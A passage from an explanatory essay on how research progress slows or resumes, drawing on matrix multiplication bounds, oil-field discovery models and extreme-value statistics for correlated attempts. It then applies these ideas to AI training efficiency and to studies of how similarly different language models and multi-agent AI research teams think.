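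Li then applies this lemma once to the object that Strassen analysed in 1987, and the bound drops from 2.479 to 2.322. The laser method never reached a bound that low in four decades, even with the better identity of 1990. The method of analysis therefore held the field back, because the object that allowed this large improvement had been available since 1987.

OpenAI used polynomials to do the rest. A polynomial with a coefficients can be multiplied by one with b coefficients using only a + b − 1 multiplications, instead of the ab needed to multiply every pair of coefficients. One evaluates both polynomials at a + b − 1 points, multiplies the pairs of values and reconstructs the answer from the results. OpenAI's proof is 13 pages long, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), but gives no explicit algorithm.

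Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, supplied one. In the basic step, c polynomial multiplications do the work of c + 2, though on inputs that are longer by a factor of about 1 + 3/c. Repeating the step in many variables brings the exponent as close as desired to

$$\frac{3}{2} \times \frac{\ln\left(1 + \frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\ln\left(1 + \frac{2}{c}\right)}$$

This equals 2.367 for c = 10, which is lower than every laser-method record, and 2.261 for c = 100. When c is very large, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the formula tends to 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

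This method also has a limit. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, proved that no combination of its ingredients gives an exponent below 9/4. In October, the history of the laser method gave good reason to expect that a third method would get past this barrier too.

### The limit of the problem

No third method can. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a 111-page proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof starts by supposing that some algorithm beats 9/4. Such an algorithm could repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, eventually making them smaller than a separate theorem allows. The proof also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications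 or divisions. Earlier lower bounds had reached only a constant times n².

The theorems limit very different things:

| What the theorem limits | Exponent it can't go below |
|---|---|
| The laser method as used up to 2014 | 2.3725 |
| A wide class of its variants | 2.3078 |
| Any analysis of the Coppersmith–Winograd identity, even with the new lemma | 2.16805 |
| The polynomial method's ingredients | 2.25 |
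| Every algorithm | 2.25 |

Only the last row describes the problem itself; the others describe methods, whose limits can be above or below the problem's. Li reports a barrier of 2.16805, which is correct but which nobody could have reached.

The record sequence revealed the limit of a method. We should expect ever smaller gains when researchers keep drawing from one population of ideas, and the Barbados sugarcane breeders saw the same pattern before they began crossing plants deliberately. The sequence contains no draws from untried populations, so no statistical fit to it could have produced the figure 9/4. The experts' conjecture that the exponent was 2 was wrong in the other direction. It implied that 0.371 was left to gain in August 2026, about three times the true amount.

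Programmers can still speed up multiplication of the matrices used in practice, even though nobody can improve the exponent any more. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", meaning that its constant factors are so large that it would be faster only for absurdly large matrices.

### How much room is left in AI training?

For AI training, too, it is easy to calculate a minimum by counting the operations any method must perform. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10^25 operations in total. Any method that uses all the data must read each token at least once, which takes about 10^13 operations. By this calculation, training could become at most 6 trillion times as efficient.

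This is like the argument that the exponent of matrix multiplication must be at least 2 because there are n² answers to write down. Counting answers gives a minimum but doesn't show how close it is to the real one. For two square matrices with a million rows, the count gives a minimum of 10^12 operations, while the November theorem gives a minimum 16 times as high. For long, thin matrices, the count is nearly exact. Amanov and colleagues show that multiplying an n-by-√n matrix by a √n-by-n matrix takes hardly more than n² operations, which is about as many as there are answers. Without a proof for the particular problem, we can't know which case applies. The real minimum for training could be close to 10^13 operations or billions of times higher.

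The count could also be too high, because it assumes a particular model size and amount of data. A developer who reaches the same performance with a tenth of the tokens has a minimum one tenth as large. So even this very generous limit applies only to a particular way of training, not to every way of producing a model with the same abilities.

Physics sets a minimum energy for each operation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A chip that draws 700 watts and performs 10^15 operations a second uses 7 × 10^−13 joules for each, about 240 million times that minimum. The real margin is smaller, since an operation on ordinary hardware erases many bits. Better chips can use up this margin, but Landauer's principle doesn't limit how many operations a cleverer training method could avoid.

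## What if the large discoveries form a pool that runs out?

A research field can run short of large discoveries even if nothing limits how large a discovery can be. In the finite-pool model, each discovery leaves the pool when somebody makes it, so the biggest one left limits what the next attempt can find. Oil exploration is a good place to study this because nobody can discover the same oil field twice, and companies keep records of their wells, including the dry ones.

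### The creaming curve

A *creaming curve* shows the total amount of oil found in a region against the number of exploratory wells drilled there. It usually rises steeply and then flattens, as explorers find the largest fields first and then smaller ones. A large field lies under more ground, so even a randomly placed well is more likely to hit it. Companies also drill the most promising rock structures first. *Assessing Undiscovered Reserve Potential* examined 13 oil provinces and found that discoveries generally went from a few large fields to many small ones, whether this took 10 years or more than 60.

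Norway's continental shelf follows the pattern. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Resource Report Exploration 2018* (2018), companies drilled the first exploratory well in 1966, and by 1990 they had found about 70 percent of the volume discovered by 2017. Discoveries between 2011 and 2017 averaged about 7 million standard cubic metres of oil equivalent, or 44 million barrels. About half of the exploratory wells still found oil or gas, so companies were running out of large fields while continuing to find smaller ones.

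Part of the flattening comes from where companies explore. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Exploration* (2026), from the same agency under a new name, reports that after oil prices fell in 2014 and 2015, companies concentrated on prospects near existing platforms, where discoveries are usually small but start earning money quickly. The 21 discoveries of 2025 averaged about 3 million cubic metres, and most were in well-explored areas. The Directorate attributes the decline in size partly to this strategy and only partly to the shelf's age.

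### Three models of discovery

J. J. Arps and T. G. Roberts built the first model of this process in 1958, for the Denver basin in the western United States. They sorted fields into size classes and treated each class separately. In their model, one exploratory well finds a given field with probability cs/B, where s is the field's area, B is the area of the basin and c is the efficiency of the search. Random drilling has c = 1. After W wells, the expected share of fields of that size that explorers have found is

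$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{cs}{B}\right)^W \approx 1 - e^{-csW/B}$$

If companies drill 2,000 wells in a basin of 10,000 square miles with an efficiency of 2, they will find about 82 percent of the fields that cover 4.3 square miles, but only 13 percent of those that cover a third of a square mile.

Drew, Schuenemeyer and colleagues (1980), in *Petroleum-Resource Appraisal and Discovery Rate Forecasting in Partially Explored Regions*, improved the model in two ways. They replaced the number of wells with the area that the wells had searched, because wells drilled close together partly search the same ground. They also estimated the efficiency separately for each size class. If explorers have searched a fraction p of the basin, the share of fields found becomes

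$$1 - (1 - p)^c$$

For fields of 2 to 4 million barrels in the Denver basin, c was about 2.6, so searching half the basin would find 84 percent of them. For the smallest fields in the study, drilling was hardly better than random.

Kaufman (1992), in *Statistical Issues in the Assessment of Undiscovered Oil and Gas Resources*, reviews a second model, which he had proposed with two colleagues in 1975. It needs only the sizes of the fields in the order of their discovery. If x_i is the size of undiscovered field i, then

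$$P(\text{field } i \text{ is next}) = \frac{x_i}{\text{total size of all undiscovered fields}}$$

If each field's chance of being found next is proportional to its size, one field of size 100 among ten of size 10 has a 50 percent chance of being found first and only an 11 percent chance of remaining undiscovered after three finds. If size made no difference, the chance of remaining undiscovered would be 73 percent. Eytan Barouch and Kaufman calculated the expected size of each successive discovery under this rule. *Forecasting future oil production in Norway and the UK* (2014) applied the rule to the North Sea, sorting fields into giants and dwarfs, because extrapolating the count of small fields had given a very uncertain total.

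In 1979 Peter Bloomfield and colleagues replaced the size x in this rule with x to the power b. With b = 0, every field is equally likely to be found next. With b = 1, the chance is proportional to size, and as b grows, the order of discovery approaches largest to smallest.

J. Meisner and F. Demirmen proposed a quite different explanation in 1981. In their model the stock of fields never runs down, but b falls by the same amount with each exploratory well. Explorers begin with a knack for picking large fields and gradually lose it. Suppose that the logarithm of field size has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Weighting each size by x^b multiplies the density of y = ln x by e^(by), and

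$$e^{-(y-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2} \times e^{by} \propto e^{-(y-\mu-b\sigma^2)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The average logarithm of a discovery's size is therefore μ + bσ², which falls linearly as b falls. If σ = 2, the typical discovery shrinks by a factor of about 55 as b goes from 1 to 0.

A flattening creaming curve can come from a shrinking stock or from explorers getting worse at recognising large fields. In the second case, large fields are still as common underground as before. *Creaming* reports that a model of the second type, with b decaying exponentially, fits Norwegian discoveries well. A series of ever smaller discoveries is therefore not enough to show that the large ones are gone.

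### How the forecasts fared

Drew and colleagues tested their model on the Denver basin by using the first 3,638 exploratory wells to forecast what the next 7,929 would find. In most size classes, the forecast number of fields was close to the actual number. But the largest fields are the rarest, and Drew and colleagues acknowledged that companies had already found most of them by the time there were enough data to forecast them.

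A forecast made in 1980 for the Gulf of Mexico did worse. *Realtime Validation of an Oil- and Gas-Resource Assessment* (1990) compared it with the discoveries of 1977 to 1985 in two age groups of rock.

| Rocks | Fields forecast | Fields found | Barrels forecast | Barrels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miocene–Pliocene | 222 | 280 | 1.8 billion | 3.4 billion |
| Pleistocene | 79 | 85 | 0.7 billion | 1.0 billion |

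The forecast number of fields was roughly right, but the forecast volume was 47 percent too low in the older rocks and 30 percent too low in the younger ones. Most of the error came from fields that companies already knew about. The forecasters had calibrated the model with engineers' early estimates of these fields' sizes, which the engineers later raised. Between 1980 and 1988, these revisions added about as much oil and gas as new discoveries did.

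There is less evidence on the third type of model. *Comparison of Several Petroleum Forecasting Models* (Schuenemeyer and Drew, 1986) applied Meisner and Demirmen's method to the western Gulf of Mexico. Unlike the Arps–Roberts model, the method gives a range for the amount of oil still to be found, but the range depends heavily on the success rate the forecaster assumes for future wells.

All these forecasts are weakest for the largest fields. Kaufman describes a Canadian area with more than 2,500 discovered deposits, where a lognormal distribution fitted all but the very smallest and the very largest. He also recounts a long dispute over whether field sizes are lognormal or closer to a power law. John Davis and Ted Chang found that the best-fitting Pareto distribution, a power law, predicted far too many large fields in two mature American regions. Their opponents replied that companies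 often don't report small fields because they aren't worth developing, which can make a power law look lognormal.

*Has the Largest Field Been Discovered Yet?* (Schuenemeyer, Kaufman and Faith, 2016) examines the statistical systems that the American and Canadian governments use to forecast the sizes of undiscovered fields. Part of each system drops the assumption that large fields are easier to find. This changes the forecast sizes substantially and makes the total look more certain than it should.

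### Johan Sverdrup

In 2010 the flattening Norwegian curve jumped. Lundin Norway, then a fairly small company, found oil in a mature part of the North Sea, in an area that earlier companies had licensed and given up. The field, Johan Sverdrup, holds about 400 million cubic metres, or 2.5 billion barrels. GEO ExPro's *Small is also beautiful* describes it as the world's largest oil discovery of 2010. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, the field accounts for 24 percent of all the oil and gas discovered on the shelf between 2000 and 2017, while the 175 smallest of the period's 257 discoveries together account for 14 percent.

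Under the simple models, finding such a large field so late is almost impossible. Suppose that by 2010 companies had found half of all fields with 10 million cubic metres. If the chance of discovery were proportional to size, the probability that a field 40 times as large was still undiscovered would be 1/2 to the power 40, or about one in a trillion. Even with b = 1/2, it would be only about 1 in 80. Johan Sverdrup must have been much harder to recognise than its size suggests. Lundin's exploration chief, Hans Chr. Rønnevik, said that much of the secret of finding new fields in mature areas is to go through old data with new enthusiasm and in an updated context, according to a history that the Norwegian Offshore Directorate cites.

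The Johan Sverdrup oil field is smaller than earlier finds such as Troll and Statfjord, so it would not count in record statistics. But a discovery can matter a great deal without setting a record, because its oil adds to the oil from other fields. The same is true of AI training methods that developers can combine.

### New pools

Geologists call a group of deposits with a common geological history a *play*. The creaming curve for one play can flatten while another play is still unexplored.

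Brazil's pre-salt fields, a famous example, lie in deep water off the coast, beneath a thick layer of salt. Companies had drilled the rocks above the salt long before they explored those below. In 2006 the national oil company, Petrobras, discovered the giant Tupi field under the salt of the Santos Basin. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Giant fields retain dominance in reserves growth*, the Santos Basin contains 13.2 percent of the reserves in the giant fields discovered in the new century, second only to the Amu-Darya basin in Central Asia. The number of giant fields discovered worldwide had been falling since the 1960s but rose again in the 2000s. AAPG Explorer's *discoveries changed the game* also credits new geological ideas and technologies for the very large discoveries of those years.

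Pools can open for other reasons too:

- In the Denver basin, a railway company opened 4,400 square miles of almost unexplored land to drilling in 1969. The area in which companies were willing to drill had barely grown for a decade, and now it expanded again.
- In Norway, the company Aker BP returned to a gas field that had shut down more than 20 years earlier. It drilled long horizontal wells through thin layers of oil that earlier explorers had considered too difficult or unprofitable. One of these wells made the shelf's largest discovery of 2025. Some of the oil had moved into the reservoir only after companies removed the gas.

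Nobody can know how much a pool holds before exploring it. In 2017 Norway's official estimate of undiscovered oil and gas rose by 37 percent, to 4 billion cubic metres, mainly because the Norwegian Offshore Directorate had mapped part of the northern Barents Sea. The estimate's 90 percent range was 2.3 to 6.2 billion, and that covers only the kinds of geological setting that geologists have thought of. The Directorate calls the rest "unknown unknowns" and says that existing methods can't quantify them.

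### The largest item left when size makes no difference

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 items and size has no effect on an item's chance of discovery. When researchers have found 900, the other 100 are a random sample of the original pool. If R items remain, the typical size of the largest is therefore the typical maximum of R draws, which is R^(1/alpha) for Pareto sizes and ln R for exponential sizes with mean 1. But R falls as the number of draws N rises.

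| Distribution of sizes | Largest of 1,000 | Largest of the remaining 100 | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, alpha = 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| Pareto, alpha = 2 | 32 | 10 | 68% |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 4.6 | 33% |
| Normal | 3.1 | 2.3 | 25% |

The heavy-tailed pool depletes fastest proportionally, whereas with fresh draws the heavy tail made record jumps grow. Both results come from the wide gap between the best item and the second best, which is the amount gained when a fresh draw becomes the new best and the amount lost when researchers take the best item out of a pool.

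The size of the best remaining item depends a good deal on luck. When researchers have found 90 percent of the items, there is a 10 percent chance that the largest is still undiscovered. The chance that they have found all of the top ten is 0.9 to the power 10, or 35 percent. These probabilities are the same for every tail, but the size of the best remaining item depends on the tail. If that item is the tenth-largest, it is typically about a tenth as large as the original best under a Pareto tail with alpha = 1, and about two-thirds as large under an exponential tail.

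Each unit of effort finds about the same share of the remaining discoveries, so the number left falls exponentially with effort. The size of the largest one left falls by a constant percentage per unit of effort if sizes have a Pareto tail, and by a constant amount if the tail is exponential. Researchers also waste a growing share of their effort on rediscoveries, although the overlap between their finds can help estimate how many discoveries remain.

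### The largest item left when large items are easier to find

Now let an item's chance of discovery rise as its size to the power b, with b above 0. After an amount of effort W, an item of size x is still undiscovered with probability

$$e^{-W x^b}$$

if we choose the unit of effort suitably. This is the Arps–Roberts formula with x^b in place of area. It also gives the same order of discovery as the sequential rule of Kaufman and Bloomfield, because the next item that researchers find is always a given one with probability proportional to its x^b.

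Suppose that the pool originally held n(x) items of roughly size x. The expected number left is n(x) times the probability above. The largest remaining item is near the size at which this number falls to one:

$$n(x)\,e^{-W x^b} = 1 \quad \text{so} \quad x = \left(\frac{\ln n(x)}{W}\right)^{1/b}$$

The tail affects the result only through the logarithm of n(x), which changes slowly. Increasing the number of items of a given size from a thousand to a million only doubles the logarithm. The largest remaining item therefore shrinks roughly as W^(−1/b), whatever the tail.

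The next table shows how well this approximation holds for a pool of a million items with b = 1. Each column starts at a level of effort high enough to have already removed the very largest items.

| Effort, compared with the start | Largest remaining, Pareto with alpha = 1 | Largest remaining, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,850 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 550 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 73 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.007 |

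Before any search, the largest items in the two pools differ by a factor of about 70,000. Yet in both pools, each tenfold increase in effort divides the size of the largest remaining item by 6 to 13. This decline can't continue much further in the Pareto column, because the smallest items have size 1 and another tenfold increase in effort would leave only about four items.

Halving the size of the largest remaining item takes about 2^b times as much effort, or twice as much for b = 1 and four times as much for b = 2. Progress is slower when search favours large items more strongly, because such a search removes the largest items early and each item left is then much harder to find than the ones before it.

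If cumulative effort grows at rate g, the size of the largest remaining item shrinks at about g/b per year. With g = 10 percent and b = 1, its size halves every seven years. If yearly effort stays constant instead, halving it takes another fifty years in a field that has already searched for fifty.

### Is AI research like drilling for oil?

Christiano's low-hanging fruit argument requires b to be above 0, which means that researchers tend to find the large improvements first. In oil exploration, large fields tend to be found first because they are wider targets. Improvements to AI training have no physical size to make the large ones easier to hit, so developers can favour those only if they can recognise them in advance, from theory or from trials on small models.

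Even oil companies, with detailed surveys of the rock, judge the size of a deposit poorly before they drill. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Exploration look-back analyses* describes a study of 195 exploratory wells drilled between 1990 and 1997, which found that companies had overestimated the amount of oil and gas by an average factor of 2.5. AI developers have a similar problem, because some methods show their value only in a full-scale trial. If small trials don't help predict a method's final value, b is close to 0.

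The value of b could even be negative, if the largest improvements need long theoretical work or expensive trials. Suppose that b = −1, so that an improvement ten times as large is ten times as hard to find. A search thorough enough to find practically every improvement of size 10 would then have only a 10 percent chance of finding a given improvement of size 1,000. A field could find almost everything in its pool and still miss the largest improvement. Drew and colleagues ruled out such a pattern for oil in the long run, because discoveries would become more frequent until the search ended, but nothing rules it out in research. In matrix multiplication, the large improvement of 2026 came only after decades of tiny ones.

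AI improvements also affect one another's value, whereas one oil field seldom changes the size of another. Two training methods that eliminate the same wasted computation are worth less together than the sum of their separate gains. Other discoveries make old ideas more valuable. Researchers had known how to train neural networks with several layers since the 1980s, but large networks became practical only when graphics processors made the computation cheap. The new hardware enlarged some discoveries already in the pool and brought others within reach. New data or a new architecture (the network's basic design) can do the same.

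How much this matters depends on how fast new pools open compared with how fast researchers drain them. Suppose the largest discovery left in a pool halves in size every two years as researchers search, and a new pool with an equally large best discovery opens at random once every ten years on average. At a typical moment, the newest pool is about seven years old, and its best remaining discovery is 9 percent of the original size. If twice as many researchers drain pools twice as fast but open no more of them, this falls to 0.8 percent. If they also open pools twice as often, it stays at 9 percent, and it would stay there with any number of researchers as long as both rates grew in proportion.

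So adding researchers shrinks the largest remaining item only if more of the extra effort goes into existing pools than into opening new ones. Evenson and Kislev drew much the same distinction between applied and basic research. Financial incentives favour the existing pools. A company that drills the first well in an untested area pays the whole cost, while its competitors learn from the result for free. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate argues that companies therefore explore such areas less than would be best for society. An AI laboratory that tests an expensive new approach is in a similar position, unless it can keep the result secret.

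Opening a new pool also takes someone who thinks differently from the rest. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Summary* reports that the number of oil companies on the shelf has more than halved since 2013. It warns that this concentration can reduce the diversity of geological ideas, which has been crucial for large discoveries.

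## What happens when researchers, or copies of one AI model, think alike?

Most of the formulas so far assume that attempts are independent. But researchers who took the same courses and read the same papers tend to try the same things, and copies of one AI model may be even more alike. If a thousand copies all propose the same change to a training method, the company pays for a thousand tests, but they count as only one attempt in the formulas.

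The *effective number of draws* measures how much correlation lowers the expected best result. It is the number of independent draws that would have the same expected best as a larger, correlated set.

### Groups that repeat one another

In the simplest case, attempts resemble each other only within groups of size k, such as k copies of one model working from the same instructions. Majumdar and colleagues handle such cases by keeping only the best draw from each group. The best of these N/k winners is also the best draw overall, and the winners are roughly independent, so N draws behave like N/k independent draws. This is exact if the draws within each group are identical. If they differ somewhat, a group's winner is better than a typical draw, so similarity reduces the effective number of draws by less.

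Replacing N with N/k in the typical maximum gives the cost for an exponential tail (left) and a Pareto tail (right):

$$\ln\frac{N}{k} = \ln N - \ln k \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{N}{k}\right)^{1/\alpha} = \frac{N^{1/\alpha}}{k^{1/\alpha}}$$

The best result falls by a fixed amount, ln k, in the exponential field and shrinks by a factor of k^(1/alpha) in the Pareto field. The next table shows the expected best of a million draws.

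| Tail | All independent | Identical groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Exponential | 14.4 | 9.8 |
| Pareto, alpha = 2 | 1,770 | 177 |
| Bounded, nu = 4 (distance left to the ceiling) | 0.029 | 0.091 |

Duplication does not permanently slow progress if the groups stay the same size. When cumulative attempts N grow at rate g and group size k stays at 100, N/k also grows at g. The field sets about 4.6 fewer records in total (the natural logarithm of 100), but new ones still arrive at g a year, and an average record is still worth 1/g years of progress. Duplication can keep holding back progress if the groups grow. If a laboratory makes ten times as many attempts by running ten times as many identical copies of each agent, N/k stays the same, so the laboratory's expected best result does too.

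### The extremal index

Real groups rarely have such clear edges. The *extremal index*, written θ (theta), extends the argument to sequences in which each attempt resembles its neighbours. For high levels x,

$$P(\text{best of } N \le x) \approx F(x)^{\theta N}$$

where θ lies between 0 and 1, so the effective number of draws is θN. Lebedev (2020), in *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications*, explains that very high values then come in clusters with an average size of 1/θ. He also notes that the limit law keeps its type, so a field with Fréchet extremes still has them after its researchers start copying each other. Identical groups of k have θ = 1/k.

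In another example, the teams stand in a line and each reports the better of its own idea and the next team's. Every outstanding idea then appears twice, so θ is 1/2.

The extremal index, θ, measures clustering only among the very best results, and similar draws don't necessarily cluster there. Suppose two normal draws have a correlation of 0.5, and the first exceeds a level that only one draw in a million exceeds. The chance that the second also exceeds that level is still less than 1 percent. Similar draws can therefore be almost as useful for exploration as independent ones, provided each resembles only a few others. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) gives the general condition for a sequence of normal draws. If the correlation between draws fades faster than 1/ln h, where h is their distance in the sequence, θ equals 1.

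Jones treated his recipes as independent even when they share most of their ingredients. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (Heiny, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies normal draws that each carry two labels and are correlated only if they share one. Recipes with two ingredients would have this structure. The correlation between recipes that share an ingredient can't exceed 1/2, and for any fixed value below that, the best recipe has the same limiting distribution as if all recipes were independent. The theorem doesn't cover the harder case of recipes that share 39 of 40 ingredients.

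### A component that everyone shares

The arguments above fail when every attempt is correlated with every other, no matter how many attempts there are. This happens if the whole field relies on the same textbook assumptions, or if every agent runs on the same model.

Suppose each draw is normal and any two have correlation ρ (rho). We can then split each draw into a shared part, Z₀, and an individual part, Z_i, all of them independent standard normal variables. *Sharp threshold for alignment of graph databases with Gaussian weights* (2020) uses this split in a lemma about the maximum:

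$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i$$

$$\text{best of } N = \sqrt{\rho}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_N)$$

The shared part is the same for everyone, so searching more can't improve it, and its average is zero. The expected best is therefore √(1−ρ) times what it would be for independent draws. Since the independent value is roughly √(2 ln N), this gives

$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{2\ln N} = \sqrt{2\ln N^{1-\rho}}$$

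and the effective number of draws is roughly N^(1−ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the rough formula treats a million draws as equivalent to 1,000 independent draws. The exact calculation multiplies 4.86, the expected best of a million independent draws, by 0.707 to get 3.44, which is the expected best of about 2,000 independent draws. The table gives exact values for other cases.

| Correlation ρ | Effective draws out of 1,000 | Effective draws out of 1,000,000 |
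|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 570 | 290,000 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 10 |

At a correlation of 0.9, a million attempts are worth ten.

The shared part doesn't change the ranking of the draws, so records appear exactly as often as before, but each improves on the last by less. With ρ = 0.5, the average record jump after a million draws falls from 0.20 to 0.14 standard deviations. Counting records alone would not reveal this drop.

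The shared part also makes the whole field's success depend on one random draw, Z₀. The best of a million independent normal draws has a standard deviation of about 0.25. With ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.73, nearly all of it from Z₀.

How much a shared part costs depends on the tail. Jain (2018), in *Extreme value distribution for weakly correlated fitnesses in block model*, studied it in biology, where a mutation in one block of a protein leaves the other blocks unchanged, so all single mutants have those blocks in common. For power-law tails, the best mutant follows the same limit law as independent draws. For normal tails, its distribution approaches that of the shared part, and exponential tails give a new law. To compare the costs, let each result be the sum of a shared part and an individual part with the same distribution, so that ρ = 0.5 wherever the variance is finite.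 A million attempts are then worth:

| Tail of each part | Effective draws |
|---|---|
| Normal | 2,000 |
| Exponential | 170,000 |
| Pareto, alpha = 2 | 500,000 |

When the shared and individual parts are both normal, an outstanding sum usually needs both to be good, and the field gets only one try at the shared part. With Pareto tails, one enormous part is enough to make the sum outstanding, and the field still gets a million tries at the individual part. If the parts multiply instead of adding, as with compute-efficiency multipliers, the same reasoning applies to their logarithms. The logarithm of a Pareto variable is exponential, so Pareto multipliers belong in the exponential row.

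A field can recover much of the loss by splitting into schools that share nothing. If ten schools divide the million normal attempts among them, with ρ = 0.5 inside each school and zero between schools, the field gets ten draws of the shared part instead of one, and the effective number of attempts rises from 2,000 to about 50,000. A single school would need about 500 million attempts to do as well.

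### Blind spots

So far, every attempt has had some chance of being excellent. A shared blind spot is worse because if nobody in a field would ever think of a certain kind of method, more attempts can only bring the best result closer to the limit of the methods they do think of.

Repeated sampling of one AI model shows how blind spots blend into mere difficulty. Let p be the model's chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, and suppose the attempts at that problem are independent. The chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. But p differs between problems, and the hardest ones come to dominate the average. If the density of p across problems is s × p^(s−1), the share still unsolved after N attempts is approximately

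$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N \, s\,p^{s-1}\,dp \approx \Gamma(1+s)\,N^{-s}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, here a constant near 0.9. With s = 0.3, 23 percent of problems remain unsolved after 100 attempts and 6 percent after 10,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts halves the remainder. If the model has no chance at all on another 5 percent of problems, the unsolved share never falls below that.

In a finite pool, a shared blind spot determines how large the best remaining discovery can be. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 items whose sizes have a Pareto tail with alpha = 2, and every researcher overlooks the same random tenth of them. However many researchers there are, the largest item left after they find everything else typically has size 10, compared with 32 for the largest in the original pool.

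### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Running several companies' models side by side does not give fully independent attempts, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs of models agreed 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 71 models, they agreed 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance.

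Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so agreeing on them more often than chance is weak evidence that models think alike. But this does not as easily explain why some models agreed more than others. Models from the same developer or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and design. Laboratories want their most accurate models to do research, and those models' mistakes overlap most.

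The study also simulated twenty firms that each use a language model to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If the firms ranked people at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Five or six firms ranking at random would leave about the same share without an interview. Some of those applicants may have deserved rejection, but an unusual research idea sent to twenty AI reviewers is likewise more likely to be rejected by all of them than if they judged independently.

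Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that language models often give similar answers even to open-ended questions, which have no single right answer. They asked 25 models 100 such questions, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. On their scale, answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

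*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objected that unrelated questions are a poor baseline. Two answers to the same question share a topic and a format, and their similarity score is typically about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains, but less than the first comparison suggested.

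The critics' own data also show strong concentration. When they asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the concentration might reflect human habit rather than a defect of the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. Kim and colleagues do cite a human comparison by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

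None of these similarity scores is the ρ in the formula. Two proposals with similar wording can perform very differently when tested, and two that look different can fail for the same reason. To estimate ρ, researchers would have to carry out many ideas from each model and compare the results. The estimate matters because with ρ = 0.8, a million attempts would be worth only about 40 independent ones.

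### Teams of AI researchers

Studies of AI-generated research ideas address the question more directly. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of AI agents discuss 20 topics and write more than 10,000 research proposals. They estimated the number of distinct ideas with the Vendi score, which matched experts' judgments of which set was more varied in 87 percent of comparisons. The score per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven, which means the total barely rose, from about 3.1 distinct ideas to 3.3.

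Chen and colleagues blame the conversation more than the models. Groups in which every agent played a junior researcher scored 8.08, while groups of experts from different fields scored only 4.65, although the experts' proposals were rated slightly better. When agents can read each other's suggestions, they tend to agree. Someone who wants only the best of many ideas may therefore do better to have the agents work separately and compare their results at the end.

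*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Adding agents, lengthening their discussion and giving them more varied roles each made the ideas more diverse. Both studies found that more agents add some variety, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the gain can be small.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that a thousand ideas can each look new compared with the published literature and still follow a handful of templates. Judging proposals one at a time would miss this repetition.

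There is some evidence that variety improves results as well as proposals. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, studied AI agents on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competition problems. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which builds on their work, reports that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts how well it does on MLE-bench. *FML-bench* (2025) found that among different agent programs using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. When a single program ran on different models, however, diversity mattered less than abilities such as reasoning and writing code. A weaker model draws its attempts from a worse distribution, even if its ideas are varied.

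### Can anyone make the attempts more independent?

Developers can easily change a model's instructions, tools and starting materials. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request for metaphors reduced the share of the most common idea from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that better prompts for design problems made individual ideas more unusual, but that solutions from different models still resembled one another.

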